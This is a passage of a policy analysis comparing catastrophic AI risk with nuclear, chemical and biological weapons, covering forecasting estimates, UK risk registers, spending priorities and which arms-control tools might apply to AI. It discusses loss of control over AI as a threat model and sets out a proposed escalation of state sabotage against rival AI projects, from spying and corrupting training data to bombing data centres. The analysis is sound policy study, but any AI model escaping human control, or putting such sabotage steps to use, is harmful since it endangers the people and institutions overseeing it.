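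The tournament's specialists gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.35 per cent, about one-sixtieth of the MIT study's highest figure, 21 per cent. Most of that gap may not reflect disagreement, since the tournament took place three years earlier and counted only catastrophes that killed some 800 million people. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons is similarly difficult. On the tournament's closest question, superforecasters gave a 4 per cent probability that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in one event by 2030. That figure and the MIT study's 21 per cent do not show that AI is five times as dangerous, because different people gave them, for different lengths of time and different kinds of harm. The MIT study's weapons category also includes nuclear weapons developed or used with AI.

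### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject using estimates of the probability of extinction from AI to guide policy. They argue that a probability can rest on the frequency of similar past events, as an insurer's does, or on a well-tested theory, as an astronomer's estimate of an asteroid impact does. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no such theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. People's judgements can be worth using if they have a good record on similar questions, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

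Ordinary forecasting contests barely penalise people who exaggerate very small risks. A common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an event has a one in a million chance of happening and a forecaster says 1 per cent. If the event does not happen, as is almost certain, the penalty is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, although the forecast was 10,000 times too high. By comparison, a 50 per cent forecast always receives a penalty of 0.25. A superforecaster could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars and still be very wrong about the chance of extinction.

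Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is that, in a democracy, a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine. If the reason is a number from a panel that cannot show how it reached that number, citizens who disagree have no reasoning to dispute.

Survey evidence supports part of their case. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement pointed to a test in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought that specialists and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which nobody had tested. AI experts also disagree for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025)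 found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried. This may be because learning about the research causes worry, or because worried people are more likely to read it.

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a £1 billion programme would reduce by a tenth the chance of a catastrophe that kills 1 million people, and the government values each life saved at £2 million. The catastrophe would cost £2 trillion, so the programme is worth £200 billion multiplied by the probability p of the catastrophe. It pays for itself if

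p > £1 billion / £200 billion = 0.5 per cent.

A minister who rejects the programme because of its cost is acting as if the probability were below 0.5 per cent. Stating that figure lets others challenge it, which partly answers the democratic objection.

The reply is correct, but it does not improve the estimates. It shows that a decision may need much less than an exact probability. If a policy is worthwhile when the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 1 per cent, both the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13 per cent and the specialists' 12 per cent support it. If the threshold is 5 per cent, only the specialists' estimate does, so a government's choice of estimate determines its decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong in the second case and matters much less in the first.

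### The same objection applied to nuclear war

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war also depend on personal judgement, because the historical frequency of a nuclear catastrophe is zero and no tested theory predicts what leaders will do in a crisis. One team in the tournament admitted that adjusting a frequency of zero for near misses was bound to be very subjective.

The two groups did agree more closely about nuclear weapons than about AI, though only for the smaller of the two outcomes. Dividing the specialists' median by the superforecasters' gives a simple measure of disagreement:

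| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 | 100 |

On extinction, the two groups disagree almost as much about nuclear weapons as about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of the nuclear disagreement to doubts about nuclear winter. The groups disagree most about engineered pathogens. Even where they agree, they could be wrong, since both may have relied on the same few decades of history.

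Anyone who rejects the 12 per cent estimate for AI because it is only opinion should therefore be similarly suspicious of the 8 per cent estimate for nuclear weapons. The past does, however, put a tighter limit on the nuclear risk. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, an assessor can rule out a constant yearly chance above about 4 per cent. The four years since ChatGPT's release rule out only a yearly chance above about 53 per cent, and even that assumes that the AI systems of 2022 and 2026 are equally dangerous. Physicists can also calculate how severe a nuclear catastrophe would be, at least up to the point where the soot rises. For loss of control over AI, the number of deaths is as much a matter of judgement as the likelihood.

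## Reconciling rankings that disagree, and setting priorities

Nine assessments published since 2023 discuss AI and weapons, and no two of them make quite the same comparison.

| Assessment | AI risk | Weapons risk | Period | Measure | Who judged | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Adverse effects of AI and related technologies | Weapons of mass destruction | To 2050 | Likelihood × severity, each rated 1 to 7 | 1,111 officials, experts and others | Tied |
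| World Economic Forum | Adverse outcomes of AI | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | Two years; ten years | Severity, rated 1 to 7 | About 1,300 people from its network | Weapons over two years, AI over ten |
| UK Government (National Risk Register) | No scored entry | CBRN attacks; a nuclear miscalculation abroad | Two years for attacks | Bands of likelihood and impact | Departments, with outside challenge | No order |
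| Willis and colleagues | AI's contribution to other catastrophes; human disempowerment | Nuclear war; engineered pathogens, under pandemics | 30 years | Words, with some borrowed forecasts | 19 authors at RAND | No order |
| Harris and colleagues | AI used as a weapon; loss of control | Mainly an analogy | None fixed | Words, partly from interviews | Three authors at Gladstone AI | No order |
| ODNI | Adversaries' use of AI | Threats to the United States from weapons of mass destruction | Mainly the coming year | Analysts' judgement | US intelligence agencies | No order, though only weapons are a listed top concern |
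| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects | Biological and chemical weapons made with AI's help | To 2030 | Review of research | More than 100 experts | No order |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Deaths caused by AI | Deaths caused by nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens | To 2100 | Probability | Superforecasters and specialists | Catastrophe: nuclear (superforecasters) or AI (specialists). Extinction: AI |
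| Saeri and colleagues | 24 AI risks | Weapons developed or used with AI | To 2030 | Chance of each level of harm | 272 experts | No order |

Only the UN, the World Economic Forum and the Forecasting Research Institute rank AI against weapons of mass destruction. The Forum and the institute are private bodies, and the UN's result is a tie, so no official assessment in the table ranks AI clearly above or below these weapons.

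### Disagreements that disappear

A reader can check whether two assessments conflict by matching their definitions, periods and measures and seeing whether any difference remains. The World Economic Forum's two rankings, for example, don't conflict, because the same respondents gave them for different periods.

The UK register scores CBRN attacks but not AI, while both groups in the forecasting tournament thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. These results can be reconciled because British officials score harm to the UK over two or five years and leave out highly unlikely extremes, whereas the forecasters were asked about the whole species by 2100. Similarly, the US intelligence agencies looked mainly at what adversaries might do in the coming year, while Harris and colleagues warned about loss of control without giving a date.

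Two risk estimates can differ greatly because they cover different periods. The tournament's AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.35 per cent by 2030 and 12 per cent by 2100. If one newspaper quoted the first figure and another quoted the second, they would seem to disagree by a factor of 34, although both were reporting the same specialists' views.

Definitions can have a similar effect. The World Economic Forum defines a global risk by its effect on a significant share of "global GDP, population or natural resources", so a purely economic disaster qualifies. The tournament counted only deaths. Someone who expects AI to put hundreds of millions of people out of work but kill almost nobody could give it a high rating in the Forum's survey and a probability near zero in the tournament.

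### Disagreements that remain

The UN survey's tie between AI and weapons is harder to reconcile with the Forum's ten-year ranking, in which AI is 15 places above weapons. AI ranks higher on the Forum's list when the period is longer, and the UN asked about an even longer period. If the period were the only difference, AI should have ranked well above weapons in the UN survey too.

A more likely explanation is that the UN asked people to rate severity without considering likelihood, which moves weapons up the ranking, and the World Economic Forum did not. The choice of respondents may also matter. Among the 139 people under 30 in the Forum's survey, weapons ranked 10th over a ten-year horizon, compared with 20th in the whole sample. The two surveys were also more than a year apart. Nobody can tell whether the two groups disagree unless both are asked the same question at the same time.

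The clearest real disagreement is within the tournament. Superforecasters and AI specialists considered the same death toll by the same date and argued about it for months, but the specialists still thought an AI catastrophe was more than five times as likely as the superforecasters did. They disagree partly about when advanced AI will arrive, but also about what would happen afterwards, since the groups' later estimates of the chance of extinction still differed sixfold when both assumed that advanced AI would exist by 2070.

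Willis and colleagues declined to give a probability of an AI catastrophe, while the tournament's specialists gave one without having much more evidence. This disagreement is about method, and further tests of AI systems are unlikely to settle whether such a number is worth quoting.

Some disagreements are about values. For example, two ministers could accept every figure from the tournament and still disagree about how much extra weight to give humanity's survival.

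### Whether the UK Government contradicts itself

Most claims that the reports are inconsistent with each other are therefore wrong, but some individual reports are inconsistent internally. Willis and colleagues printed a table of forecasts for nuclear war but not for AI, although they had similar forecasts for both. The UN left non-state actors off its list of Global Vulnerabilities, and its scores don't explain why.

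The UK Government is a more complicated case because it treats AI as a chronic risk in the National Risk Register but includes loss of control in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's separate AI Risk Register. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the department, told Parliament in 2024 that the AI Risk Register dates from 2023. Officials record each risk's likelihood and impact in the register, according to a 2024 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business.

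Ministers have been careful not to endorse a comparison with weapons. In March 2026 Narayan wrote in a parliamentary answer that many experts take the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously, which reports the experts' view without adopting it. In May an MP asked him about warnings of existential risks "on a par with nuclear or biological threats", according to the Commons record republished by Westminster Brief. Narayan described existing regulation, new powers over chatbots and the work of the AI Security Institute, but neither accepted nor rejected the comparison.

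The government can treat AI as a gradual problem in one register and a sudden one in the other without contradicting itself, because AI can be a chronic risk while particular AI emergencies have their own scores. It already treats climate change this way, classing it as a chronic risk and scoring heatwaves and floods separately.

However, the comparison with climate change does reveal a gap in the National Risk Register. The register has scores for cyber attacks, which AI is making more sophisticated and more common, as Defence Online (2026) reported. It has none for loss of control, although officials in another department have already written scenarios for it. If those officials have also scored them, the government can't argue that loss of control is too uncertain to score, but it could still argue that an entry would add little to emergency plans. Jarvis wrote that the government chooses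 the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparedness. That is a test of usefulness to planners, so the missing entry doesn't mean the government found loss of control less dangerous than a nerve agent.

In its 2026 register, the UK Government assesses attacks over two years and accidents over five. Yet it claims in the guide to the register that it assesses every risk in the same way, and that this lets businesses compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions. An earlier edition of the register gave no scores for attacks on the UK or its partners. Professional Security, a trade magazine, found that understandable, but readers can't accurately compare a threat with one whose score is secret.

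The government also said in 2024 that it would start publishing the AI Risk Register that spring, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. Two years later Jarvis did not mention a published version. Without the scores, readers cannot tell whether the two registers agree.

### Why equal risks can have unequal priority

Even if everyone agreed on the size of two risks, a government would not know which to spend money on. Suppose it has £100 million to spend on one of these two:

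| | Likelier risk | Deadlier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reduction for £100 million | 1% | 10% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost per death prevented | £1 million | £100,000 |

The risks are equal, but the money prevents ten times as many deaths if the government spends it on the deadlier one. Even if the deadlier risk were only a tenth as large, with 1,000 expected deaths a year, spending on it would do just as much good as spending on the likelier one. In general,

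expected deaths prevented = likelihood × deaths × share of the risk removed,

and a ranking of risks leaves out the share removed.

That share usually shrinks as spending grows. Suppose the first £100 million spent on the deadlier risk prevents 1,000 deaths, and each further £100 million prevents half as many as the one before, so the next four prevent 500, 250, 125 and about 62. The government should spend the first four sums on the deadlier risk but the fifth on the likelier one, where it would prevent 100 deaths. Priorities therefore depend on current spending as well as on the risks.

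Saeri and colleagues come closest to estimating the share of the risk that could be removed. Their experts estimated that practical measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 44 per cent. Without knowing what those measures would cost, nobody can compare their benefit with what the same money would achieve against nuclear weapons.

Respondents to the UN survey thought multilateral institutions were about equally able to make AI and weapons risks less likely. When asked separately who should act, they said joint action by governments would be particularly effective against weapons. These answers are opinions about whether institutions can help, and they don't indicate what that help would cost.

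Priority should go to the risks where investment would bring the most benefit, and British officials already apply this principle on a small scale. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to share their logs of AI risks, which helps to identify where that investment should go. The toolkit covers the AI that departments use themselves rather than catastrophes, but a finance ministry could apply the same principle to nuclear war or loss of control of AI.

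### Neglect, reversibility, change and learning

Neglected risks often deserve more money because the first efforts tend to be the most productive. The organisation that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff, while the Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of a few people and no inspectors. Ten more specialists would more than double the biological unit but make little difference to the chemical weapons organisation. However, neglect alone does not justify spending, because a risk may be neglected when nobody knows how to reduce it.

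It also matters whether a government could recover from a mistake. If it prepares too little for a chemical leak, it can clean up the town and prepare better for the next one. Recovery from human extinction is impossible, and a loss of control of AI might also be permanent, so a government is justified in acting on weaker evidence of these risks than it would need for a recoverable harm. The same test applies to the remedy. A government can lift a temporary restriction on AI, but patients may have died in the meantime because they lacked a medicine that AI would have helped to discover.

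Budgets often last for several years, so officials need to know whether a risk is growing. The risks from weapons are changing as well as those from AI, though people tend to think of weapons as the stable danger. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) expects more unanticipated nuclear events as more countries develop or expand nuclear energy. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) argues that treaties on chemical and biological weapons rely on slow diplomacy and can't keep up with the technology. It also cites claims by Dutch and German intelligence agencies that Russia increasingly uses a wide range of chemical weapons.

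The tournament shows roughly how fast forecasters expected each risk to change. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the AI specialists' estimate for 2030 would grow to about 3.4 per cent by 2100. They gave 12 per cent, which implies a yearly chance about four times as high after 2030 as before. The superforecasters' estimates for a nuclear catastrophe, 1.83 per cent by 2050 and 4 per cent by 2100, imply a yearly chance that falls by about a third after 2050. If safeguards take years to build, a government has to start work on a growing risk while the risk is still too small to justify the cost.

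Research can be worth paying for even when action is not. Suppose £100 million could either prevent 100 deaths for certain or pay for an untested AI safeguard that has a 5 per cent chance of preventing 1,000 deaths and otherwise does nothing. The safeguard would prevent 50 deaths on average, so the certain option is better. Now suppose a trial could show in advance whether the safeguard works. The government would adopt it if it did and choose the certain option if it didn't, so the average number of deaths prevented would be

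0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 100 = 145.

The trial would therefore save 45 more lives on average, before counting its cost, even though the safeguard looks like the worse choice today.

According to the National Academies, a reliable risk analysis must, in principle, describe every way the present situation could lead to the harm. Analysts are much closer to doing this for the effects of a nuclear explosion than for loss of control over AI, so research on AI is more likely to change a decision. Research can help a government set priorities only if it could change a decision.

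### Whether the comparison draws attention from other dangers

Some critics object to ranking AI with weapons at all. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already causes and benefits technology companies. A similar worry is that a minister or charitable foundation that takes up AI may have less time or money to address existing nuclear weapons.

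The best evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, as a cause of immediate harm or as a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but governments could still neglect one risk while working on another, because parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff.

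The Commons exchange of May 2026 suggests that attention can also move from catastrophic risk to present harms, though one exchange proves little. When the MP asked about existential risk, part of Narayan's answer concerned powers over illegal content from chatbots. The next question came from Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, who said that the AI chatbot Grok had produced more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief.

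Rankings are poor evidence that worry about one risk has displaced worry about another, because one risk can rise only if another falls, even when nobody has become less worried about either. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 two-year ranking, weapons and related hazards fell by at least five places. AI can't have pushed them down, because it was still two places below them. Geoeconomic confrontation, economic downturn and inflation each rose eight places. Changes in severity scores are more informative. The Forum found that two-year scores fell for all the environmental risks, which shows that respondents had become less concerned about them in absolute terms.

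Funding is a better test than opinion of whether concern about AI has displaced work on nuclear risk. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, well before the 2023 statements on AI. Nuclear funding can therefore shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, so a fall since 2023 would not prove that AI was the cause. Critics would need to find funders or officials who moved money or staff from nuclear work to AI.

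Defenders of the comparison can also reply that some of the work overlaps. For example, keeping unreliable AI out of nuclear warning systems reduces both nuclear risk and AI risk. This reply is weaker for loss of control, because work on it competes with work on nuclear risk for some of the same money and specialists. The objection is therefore wrong about public concern but unproven about budgets. Governments could make the budget claim easier to check by publishing their annual spending on nuclear risk, present harms from AI, and loss of control.

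## Choosing policy: which controls on weapons carry over to AI

People who compare AI with weapons of mass destruction often conclude that governments should control it in the same way, on the unstated assumption that controls on weapons work because of features AI shares. Similar severity is not enough, since a supervolcano could kill as many people as a nuclear war, but no treaty or inspector could prevent an eruption.

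*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that nuclear, chemical and biological technologies are a better guide to AI than electricity or the printing press, because AI also has both peaceful uses and the potential for mass destruction. It recommends that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

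Whether a control can be transferred depends on more practical features:

| Feature | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Some ingredients, though many are common in industry | Samples of dangerous pathogens | Advanced chips for training; far fewer to run a finished model |
| Copying | Each weapon needs new material | Each weapon needs new material | Organisms reproduce | Anyone who has the file can copy it |
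| Civilian use | Power and medicine | Very wide | Medicine and research | Wide and growing |
| Who holds the technology | Mainly states | States and the chemical industry | Laboratories, hospitals and companies | Mainly companies, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| Visibility of breaches | Fairly good | Moderate | Poor | Good for large data centres, poor for copying and misuse |

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and an "open-weight" model is one whose weights anyone can download.

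Governments can sign treaties about their own arsenals, but they can carry out an agreement on AI only by regulating companies. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security, notes that government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, while private companies have led the development of AI. The report puts the private share of American AI computing power at almost 94 per cent.

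### Counting uranium and counting chips

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The inspectors work rather like auditors. For each site they calculate

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

and investigate if the result is larger than measurement error could explain. The IAEA assumes that a state might be able to make a bomb from about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

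Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar accounting for AI chips. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any later transfer. Officials would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there. The chips could also estimate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and shut down if someone moved them abroad.

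A rough calculation shows why this could work for the largest projects. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. A 90-day training run of that size would need

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips.

Few organisations could buy that many chips without the seller noticing, or hide the building and its power supply.

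The number of chips that matters falls over time, however. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 32,000 chips today would need 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. The IAEA can keep its figure of 25 kilograms for decades, but an AI inspectorate would have to keep lowering its threshold and would soon be counting the chips of ordinary businesses.

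Copying is a deeper problem because the accounts still balance afterwards. Stealing uranium leaves the closing stock too small, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't use this method to count the copies of a model.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium, because the core techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider chips such a bottleneck. The two sides are partly discussing different stages, since chips limit who can train the most capable model this year much more than they limit who can reach the same level later or run a stolen copy. Chip inspections are therefore a promising way to check an agreement between a few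 governments on the largest training runs, but a poor way to keep a capability from terrorists permanently.

### The chemical and biological treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a class of weapon without banning the chemicals. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. Governments must also declare certain factories. For example, phosgene was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, so a government must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year. Inspectors can visit the larger plants.

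An AI treaty could likewise ban purposes instead of the technology. For example, it could outlaw any use of AI to develop biological weapons and require companies to declare large training runs. The test of quantity would be much harder to carry over. A factory with 100 tonnes of a nerve agent ingredient and no customers looks suspicious, but the same model file may help one person design a vaccine and another design a weapon. Urbina's medicine-finding software served both purposes. Inspectors would have to test what a model can do, then check that the company was using the version they had tested.

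Governments also gave up less by banning chemical weapons than they would by banning advanced AI. Most armies had found poison gas awkward to use, and the chemical industry could carry on without it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the great powers would halt AI development when AI reached a dangerous capability such as hacking, because their armed forces want that capability.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen to a ban that nobody can check. The Soviet Union joined the treaty when it took effect in 1975 but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. After anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders found the lie hard to disprove because a weapons laboratory can use much the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory. Governments later negotiated for years over adding inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United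 States rejected the draft.

AI resembles biology in this respect, which weakens the case for a treaty without inspections. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such a treaty "toothless", because each side would continue in secret for fear that the other was doing so. Some researchers still want a ban, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). (Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.) They can fairly answer that the biological weapons treaty did some good without inspectors, since no government now openly claims a right to make such weapons. But public disapproval restrains AI less, because governments and companies are proud of building it.

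### Export controls

Two informal groups of governments coordinate export controls on materials and equipment used to make weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear weapons, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that export controls have helped to keep catastrophes from these weapons rare. This is plausible but hard to prove, because fear of retaliation and the difficulty of making the weapons would also have kept them rare.

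The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in third countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* from the news aggregator Head Topics.

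Export controls on AI chips serve a different purpose from controls on uranium. Head Topics reports that President Trump suggested China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A government would not treat the age of weapons-grade uranium as a reason to sell it to a rival. Trump's reasoning makes sense if the aim is to keep an American lead, but a chip that could help train a dangerous model in 2026 could still do so in 2029.

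Kapoor and Narayanan consider the chip controls a modest measure that reasonable people can disagree about. They doubt that the controls can stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A delay of a few months is still useful if someone uses it to prepare.

### Licences

Governments license people to run nuclear reactors and handle dangerous pathogens. In the United States, a laboratory that holds anthrax has to register, and the FBI checks the staff who have access to it. This works because few people have a legitimate need for anthrax. Gladstone AI proposed an AI counterpart in 2024, a licence to train or release a powerful model.

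A licensing authority also needs a standard of acceptable risk. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and calculations suggested that the real chance was lower. No one can make such a calculation for AI. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is more than 1,200 times Compton's limit, though it covers many decades and many systems instead of one test. Applying his limit strictly might rule out every licence, but an authority that relied on companies' own assurances might approve every application.

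Kapoor and Narayanan object that licences burden companies for harm that other people would do, and that the restrictions would keep growing. To make licensing effective, a government would have to control open-weight models and perhaps the publication of research. They point to the US government's earlier attempts to control encryption software, when it restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and policy changes later ended most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

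The encryption precedent is a good warning against controlling software in general. It does not rule out licensing a few very large developers, because encryption mainly protects people and a criminal's copy could not attack a hospital by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan's best point is that supporters of licensing should say in advance where they would stop. A threshold based on computing power would set a clear limit when it became law, but many dangerous models would soon fall below it as training came to need less computing power.

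### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear deterrence depends on mutual assured destruction, in which a state that launches a nuclear attack can expect a devastating one in return. Hendrycks and colleagues believe a similar balance already exists for AI and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligent AI would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would not start the project.

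Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the sabotage as a series of escalating steps. A rival would begin by spying on the developers' phones and messages, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail. If that did not work, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states agree in advance what each step means, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities.

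Nuclear deterrence keeps both sides safe as long as neither attacks, but under MAIM a state has to attack if it believes its rival is close to success, because waiting could be fatal. MAIM therefore depends on states knowing how close their rivals are, an objection Jason Ross Arnold (2025) raises in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one in 50 of a rival's large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that spies flag 90 per cent of these bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. About 84 per cent of the flagged projects would be harmless, and attacking any flagged project could start a conflict between nuclear powers.

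Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable, which would help to disguise an attack as a technical fault. But a government that blames the failure on a fault has no reason to stop and will probably try again. To deter it, the attacker would have to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

Hendrycks and his co-authors respond to the problem of false alarms by arguing that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to allow inspections, since a government that can prove its data centre only runs ordinary services is less likely to lose it. They suggest that AI systems could eventually carry out these inspections and report whether a site complied without revealing its secrets. Inspections would make MAIM much safer, but they would also remove most of the need for it, because governments that could verify each other's projects could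 agree on limits and enforce them in less dangerous ways.

### Hotlines and incident channels

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Neither arrangement depends on a scarce input or on inspectors, so both are relatively easy to copy for AI.

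The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it "nuclear-hotline-style" in its headline, but neither government statement it quotes mentions nuclear weapons. The White House called the incidents "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council called them "AI incidents". The new agreement is more like the agreement on nuclear accidents than the 1963 hotline, because it covers incidents and not only crises between leaders.

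InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

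The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would probably count under Triolo's trigger but perhaps not under Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but each notification might reveal something about a company's most advanced work. The two governments cannot warn each other about accidents that companies have not disclosed to them, so, as Triolo pointed out, both would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

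Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to set up the channel and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety rules, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

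On 20 November Bessent added that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than President Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more vaguely for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Until the governments publish a common text, Bessent's description is the main evidence for the wider commitment. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a computer's list of targets in a few seconds.

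American specialists broadly support such measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports an April–July 2026 survey of 111 current and former officials, officers and other experts. On AI in nuclear command, 72 per cent supported confidence-building measures, 62 per cent supported forbidding specific uses, and 59 per cent supported using AI to help verify treaties. The sample was small and most respondents already worked on AI policy, so the results don't represent national security officials in general.

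### Laws and agreements by late 2026

Governments have adopted several rules for advanced AI since 2025. Some of these rules mention weapons, usually as something AI might help people make rather than as a measure of how dangerous AI is.

| Measure | Main requirement | Where weapons appear |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Companies that sign assess and reduce severe risks | CBRN is one of four listed risks |
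| California's frontier AI law, September 2025 | Large developers publish safety plans; developers report serious incidents | Help with a CBRN weapon is one form of "catastrophic risk" |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies adopt internal controls and outside audits | Not in the reported terms |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Governments tell each other about incidents | Not in the announcements |
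| US chip rule, November 2026 | Exporters need licences for more countries | Not in the reported aim |

The EU code lists CBRN, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation as separate risks. It therefore distinguishes the risk that AI helps people make weapons from the risk that AI is itself a hazard, which are confused in many public statements. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can also comply in another way.

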